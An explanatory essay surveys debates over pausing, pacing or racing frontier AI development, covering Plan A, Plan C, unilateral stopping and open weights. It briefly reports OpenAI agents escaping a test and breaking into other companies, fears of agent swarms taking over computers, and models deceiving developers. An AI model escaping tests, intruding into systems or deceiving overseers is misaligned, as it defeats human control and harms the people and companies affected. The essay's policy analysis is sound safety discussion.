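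The pause also fits his belief that superintelligence will come eventually. It would give people some control over when superintelligence arrives and what they build first, without the all-seeing world government that he thinks permanent prevention would require. Much of what a pause requires also has to be built. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes", and argues that there is a strong case for having the option to restrain AI in case evidence shows that it is necessary. Someone who thinks the risk is small can accept this more easily than an immediate halt, since having the option to pause is much less disruptive than pausing.

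Buterin expects the time to be useful because he thinks a hostile AI would have to hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and defenders can work on protections against all of these. But people could also give an AI power voluntarily. A company might let one run its business because its competitors had done so, and a government might let one run its army for the same reason. Secure software wouldn't prevent this, since nobody would have broken in. People would have to decide which powers to keep for themselves and find a way to keep them despite competition.

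## Should people who fear powerful AI build it first?

Many people who build advanced AI fear it as much as Buterin does, but they argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful people should lead its development. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called progress in AI "inexorable" but thought people could still change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and how they introduce AI to society.

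Amodei most wanted people to develop interpretability early. This is the study of what goes on inside a model. Developers choose the data and the training method, but they don't write the rules a model ends up following, so they can't read its code to find out whether it is deceiving them. Asking the model doesn't help much, since a deceptive one would lie. Anthropic's researchers had made some progress. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see its concept of Texas activate as a step toward the answer, Austin. They had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion.

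In 2025, Amodei bet that researchers could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before that. To narrow the gap, he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He thought this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building anything more powerful. If the two countries were level, he expected slowing down to be essentially impossible. So he still thought people could influence when powerful AI arrives, but only if they were ahead.

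### From steering to slowing down

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought steering was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into other companies. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

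He also explained why he saw little point in a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to show how dangerous models would behave, so studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls halting or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

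Amodei says Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the Race to the Top, is to show that responsible practices are possible and make competitors want to copy them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that once a few people mention a practice, other companies almost always become much more interested in it.

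He admits that this works better for a leading company, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field. The benefit and the harm therefore tend to grow together, and nobody outside the industry can easily measure either. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But CA23 thinks the company's actions reveal a different strategy, which is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to work on safety, and then gamble on a pivotal act. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because both strategies require Anthropic to stay near the front.

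In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why Amodei should have so much say over the pace of AI development when his company is winning the race. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors it could compete for a $30 trillion market. Karpf doesn't think anything about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. Amodei's proposals could still be right, but his interest in the outcome is a good reason to want someone else to enforce them, as would happen under the law he proposes.

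A deeper problem is that the strategy depends on careful companies being able to make AI safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

### Two camps or two plans?

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025), the physicist Max Tegmark divides people who worry about AI safety into two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They typically say that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B don't want anyone to race, because they expect the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

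Some readers fit neither camp. One commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* wanted people to seek global coordination and also prepare for a rushed world in case that failed, but didn't think a relatively responsible developer should stop while others continued.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, argues that people can support both stopping the race by international agreement (Plan 1) and making superintelligence go well even if the race continues (Plan 2). The real choice is where to put effort. Its author thinks far more money goes to Plan 2, so even someone more hopeful about Plan 2 might do more good by working on Plan 1. The author also suspects that some people want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would be the safest.

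The two plans are easy to combine if Plan 2 means safety research, but they conflict if it means going faster. One commenter observed that anyone who has given up on stopping the race and thinks their own side is more careful has a reason to speed up.

### Stop unilaterally, raise awareness

This conflict became a public argument in the autumn of 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and influential blogger, published "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", Alexander's name for a view he rejects, so its supporters might describe it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which has three parts. AI companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect others to carry on. Their employees should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their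 company is better than its competitors. Countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. But he thinks a pause probably won't happen, so people should also have a plan for a world without one, which he calls Plan C. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander's main argument is that SURA sacrifices Plan C to improve the chances of Plan A. A world without a pause would be safer if the leading companies employed many people who cared about safety, and SURA would have those people leave. Alexander also thinks SURA would make a global pause less likely.

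The disagreement depends on how much the departure of careful people from the leading companies would change the chance of a global pause and the chance that AI goes well without one. As an invented example, suppose a pause has a 20% chance of happening, and AI goes well 90% of the time with a pause and 50% of the time without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 58%. If careful people leave and the chance of success without a pause falls to 40%, their departure would have to raise the chance of a pause from 20% to 36% to keep the overall chance at 58%.

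But if the chance of success without a pause started at only 10% and also fell by a fifth, their departure would only have to raise the chance of a pause to 22%. People who think Plan C is nearly hopeless therefore have little to lose by quitting.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is unlikely and that many of the good outcomes would have to happen without one. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. He is unsure how hard alignment (making an AI's goals compatible with human welfare) will be. But he starts from the rule that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He thinks that advancing AI uses up valuable time, and that people who quit major laboratories and raise the alarm get results. He expects that moderate versions of SURA would probably help even without a pause.

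Both men are guessing how governments and the public would react. A well-known person's resignation is more likely to affect them, but a safety team may lose just as much when an obscure engineer leaves. So it may make sense for some people to leave and others to stay. Williams's George faced a similar problem when he had to decide whether to take a job in a weapons laboratory.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops trying to make its models more capable and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. The company writes a definition of the pause that suits how its own teams work, which is much easier than negotiating one with rivals, and invites others to help improve it. If nobody else pauses, the company starts training again.

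This experiment gives up much less than closing the company, and it might be enough in a situation like Game 2, where each laboratory does best by matching its rival. But it is hard to decide whether others have followed, since a rival might pause its largest training runs while continuing smaller experiments. Irving argues that companies are bad at acting on such ambiguous evidence, so a promise to pause if others do is not always easier to get than an unconditional pause. The same problem makes it harder to know when his own kind of pause should end.

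Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect his views. He argues that companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models closely and delaying when something looks risky. Both are expensive, so a company can do them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

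The argument is plausible for a long pause, but weaker for one that delays the leader by only a few weeks. Decker also thinks that, for at least the next three years, there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. If he is right, governments have that long to negotiate, which makes it less urgent for anyone to build a lead now.

### How Plan C would work

Buterin summarises Plan C in four steps. Companies that take alignment seriously first race to widen their lead over those that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause, unless only one such company is in front. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible. Finally, they release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

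Other people use the name differently. Mowshowitz applies it to everything except working for a global pause. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes a more aggressive plan in which the leading company also halts its rivals' development worldwide. A company could follow Buterin's four steps without halting its rivals, but it would have to hope that the AI it released could protect people from less carefully built AI that followed.

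In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities people need: making each new level of AI safe, judging how much risk it brings, and holding back when necessary. Under Plan C, the same few companies need all three before their lead runs out.

It is unclear how long that would be. In 2025, Amodei hoped for a lead of one or two years over China, while CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. The difference probably depends largely on which rivals we count, since export controls can slow Chinese companies but not OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes democracies' substantial lead in computing power to export controls and to American and allied inventions. But several competing companies share that lead, so no company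 can decide on its own to use it up.

A short lead might be more useful than it seems. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, a one-month lead could allow ten months' worth of work. But researchers would be relying on an AI to solve alignment before they knew whether that AI was aligned.

Waiting until the last moment is risky too. Suppose three careful companies are each holding back a system, and each has to guess when a careless rival will be ready. If each guess is independent and as likely to be too early as too late, there is an 88% chance that at least one will release its system too soon. A firm agreement among the three would solve this problem, but they would have to keep it when each was closest to winning.

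### When everyone is the careful one

In "Contra Scott on SURA", published on 28 November, Buterin compares Plan C with the openly nationalist view that America should win the race. He thinks the two are much the same in practice, although Plan C sounds far more thoughtful. Supporters of both say that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it first. He claims only medium confidence in his argument.

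His main objection comes from Alexander's earlier writing. In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, when done properly, it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, since a bad person's punch hurts as much as a good person's. Alexander concluded that people who rely on symmetric weapons can at best hope "to win by coincidence".

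A race for computing power and talent is mostly symmetric, because chips work just as well for a careless company as for a careful one, though some talented people prefer to work for a company they trust. Buterin's test also gives different results for different parts of Anthropic's strategy. Publishing a safety method mainly helps companies that want to use it, while releasing a more capable model pushes every competitor to go faster.

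Buterin adds that both sides in a typical conflict may have good reason to think they are right, and that if neither shows the other mercy, they can ruin the world while believing they are saving it. The history of the AI industry partly supports him. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI, although the founders of Google's DeepMind also worried about AI risk. In 2021, people who had left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and said it would be a safer alternative. Each group had reasons to distrust the ones before it, and the result was more companies in the race.

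EconoTimes reports that Buterin expects the same to happen if several laboratories adopt Plan C. Each might see a competitor's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public. The pressure to stay ahead would then encourage secrecy and lead each laboratory to trust fewer people. He also doubts that the leading laboratories would share the benefits fairly, because their plans focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim to a share.

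This is a strong objection to a general rule that careful people should race, because almost any founder can claim to be careful. It is weaker against the claim that one company really is more careful than its competitors. CA23, for instance, criticises Anthropic's strategy but describes its models as obviously better behaved than OpenAI's. If outside evaluators could confirm such differences, the public wouldn't have to rely on each company's opinion of itself.

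### Ukraine and the two militias

Alexander replied that he also prefers bargains that benefit everyone. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that if a global pause fails, his next choice is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that they might fail to agree, but he doesn't think the better side should then surrender. He considers war evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert or one country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

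Pace answers with other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest its members too.

Pace's example captures a risk that Alexander's comparison with Ukraine leaves out. A careful company might cause a catastrophe by succeeding in building superintelligence, whereas the Ukrainian army isn't likely to destroy Ukraine by winning. But Pace assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and no one has that power over every AI company in the world. Anyone who did could impose the pause that Alexander wants most. Until then, the careful company has to decide what to do about rivals that nobody is stopping.

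Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists objections from people who doubt that this will change, including that neither America nor China would ever agree to a coordinated slowdown.

### Open weights and shared defence

Buterin would instead prevent any single laboratory from having a decisive lead. According to EconoTimes, he would combine public access to models with cryptographic checks, international oversight and defences that many people control. He thinks open weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people defensive tools.

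Buterin distinguishes between people who expect AI to be a revolution like the industrial one and people who expect a superintelligence that could destroy the world, perhaps within three years. The case for open weights is much easier to make on the first view. Countries without industry in the nineteenth century were at the mercy of those that had it, so people naturally want such an important technology to be shared. On the second view, sharing it could give everyone something that might kill us all.

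Even much weaker models can help attackers, and nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. By Buterin's own test, open weights are therefore a symmetric weapon unless defenders can make better use of them than attackers can. For software flaws, that depends on how quickly people write and install patches. Defenders are in an even weaker position against new diseases.

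Open models also have benefits. Hospitals and small companies can run them without sending private data abroad, and researchers can study them without anyone's permission. A country that depends on a foreign company's model can lose access overnight, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. It may therefore make sense to publish models that are useful for defence and much less capable than the most dangerous ones, while restricting those that could help someone make a biological weapon. But someone would have to set the limit, and companies that keep their models closed have an interest in setting it low.

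Debate became heated in July 2026, amid talk of banning Chinese models in the United States. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to outlaw everything that makes them good. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether the government could enforce a ban and what a ban would mean for countries that want control over their own technology.

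Buterin's plan to split a model's weights between countries, which he calls a "transparent sandbox", would give up some of the freedom of open weights in return for a check on misuse. But it could be slow. Data takes about 70 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back, so if a model needed one round trip for each word fragment, an answer of 1,000 fragments would take at least 70 seconds. That delay would annoy a chatbot user but might be acceptable for medical research.

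EconoTimes reports that Buterin presents SURA as one option for people who consider their work too dangerous. They could also leave quietly or move to work that is entirely for social benefit.

### What each plan assumes

The plans differ most in what they assume about rivals, alignment and promises.

| Plan | Would rivals catch up? | Is there time to solve alignment? | Would promises survive competition? |
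|---|---|---|---|
| Global pause (Plan A) | Not while every major country takes part | Yes, if the pause lasts long enough | Only if countries can check on each other |
| Stop alone and raise the alarm (SURA) | Probably within months, unless the alarm leads governments to act | Not unless others stop too | It doesn't rely on rivals' promises |
| Stop alone, but resume if nobody follows | Perhaps, but the company limits its losses by resuming | Some, and more if others join | The company must judge honestly whether others have stopped |
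| Careful companies race, then pause (Plan C) | Yes, but not before the leaders have used their lead | Yes, within a lead that may last from under a month to two years | Yes, even when the leaders are closest to winning |
| Slow the whole industry (Amodei's pacing) | China might, without chip controls or an agreement | An extra year or two would help greatly | Not reliably, so outsiders should check and the law should require it |
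| Open weights and shared defence | Yes, and this stops any one company from dominating | Unclear, so defences must work against badly behaved AI too | Not reliably, so no single company should have control |

People can pursue several of these plans together. For example, a company could pause alone for a month while its government negotiated with China. But Plan C and open weights conflict, because the better the public models are, the less time a careful leader can spend on safety. A global pause would also be harder to enforce if anyone could download a model just short of the limit and keep improving it.
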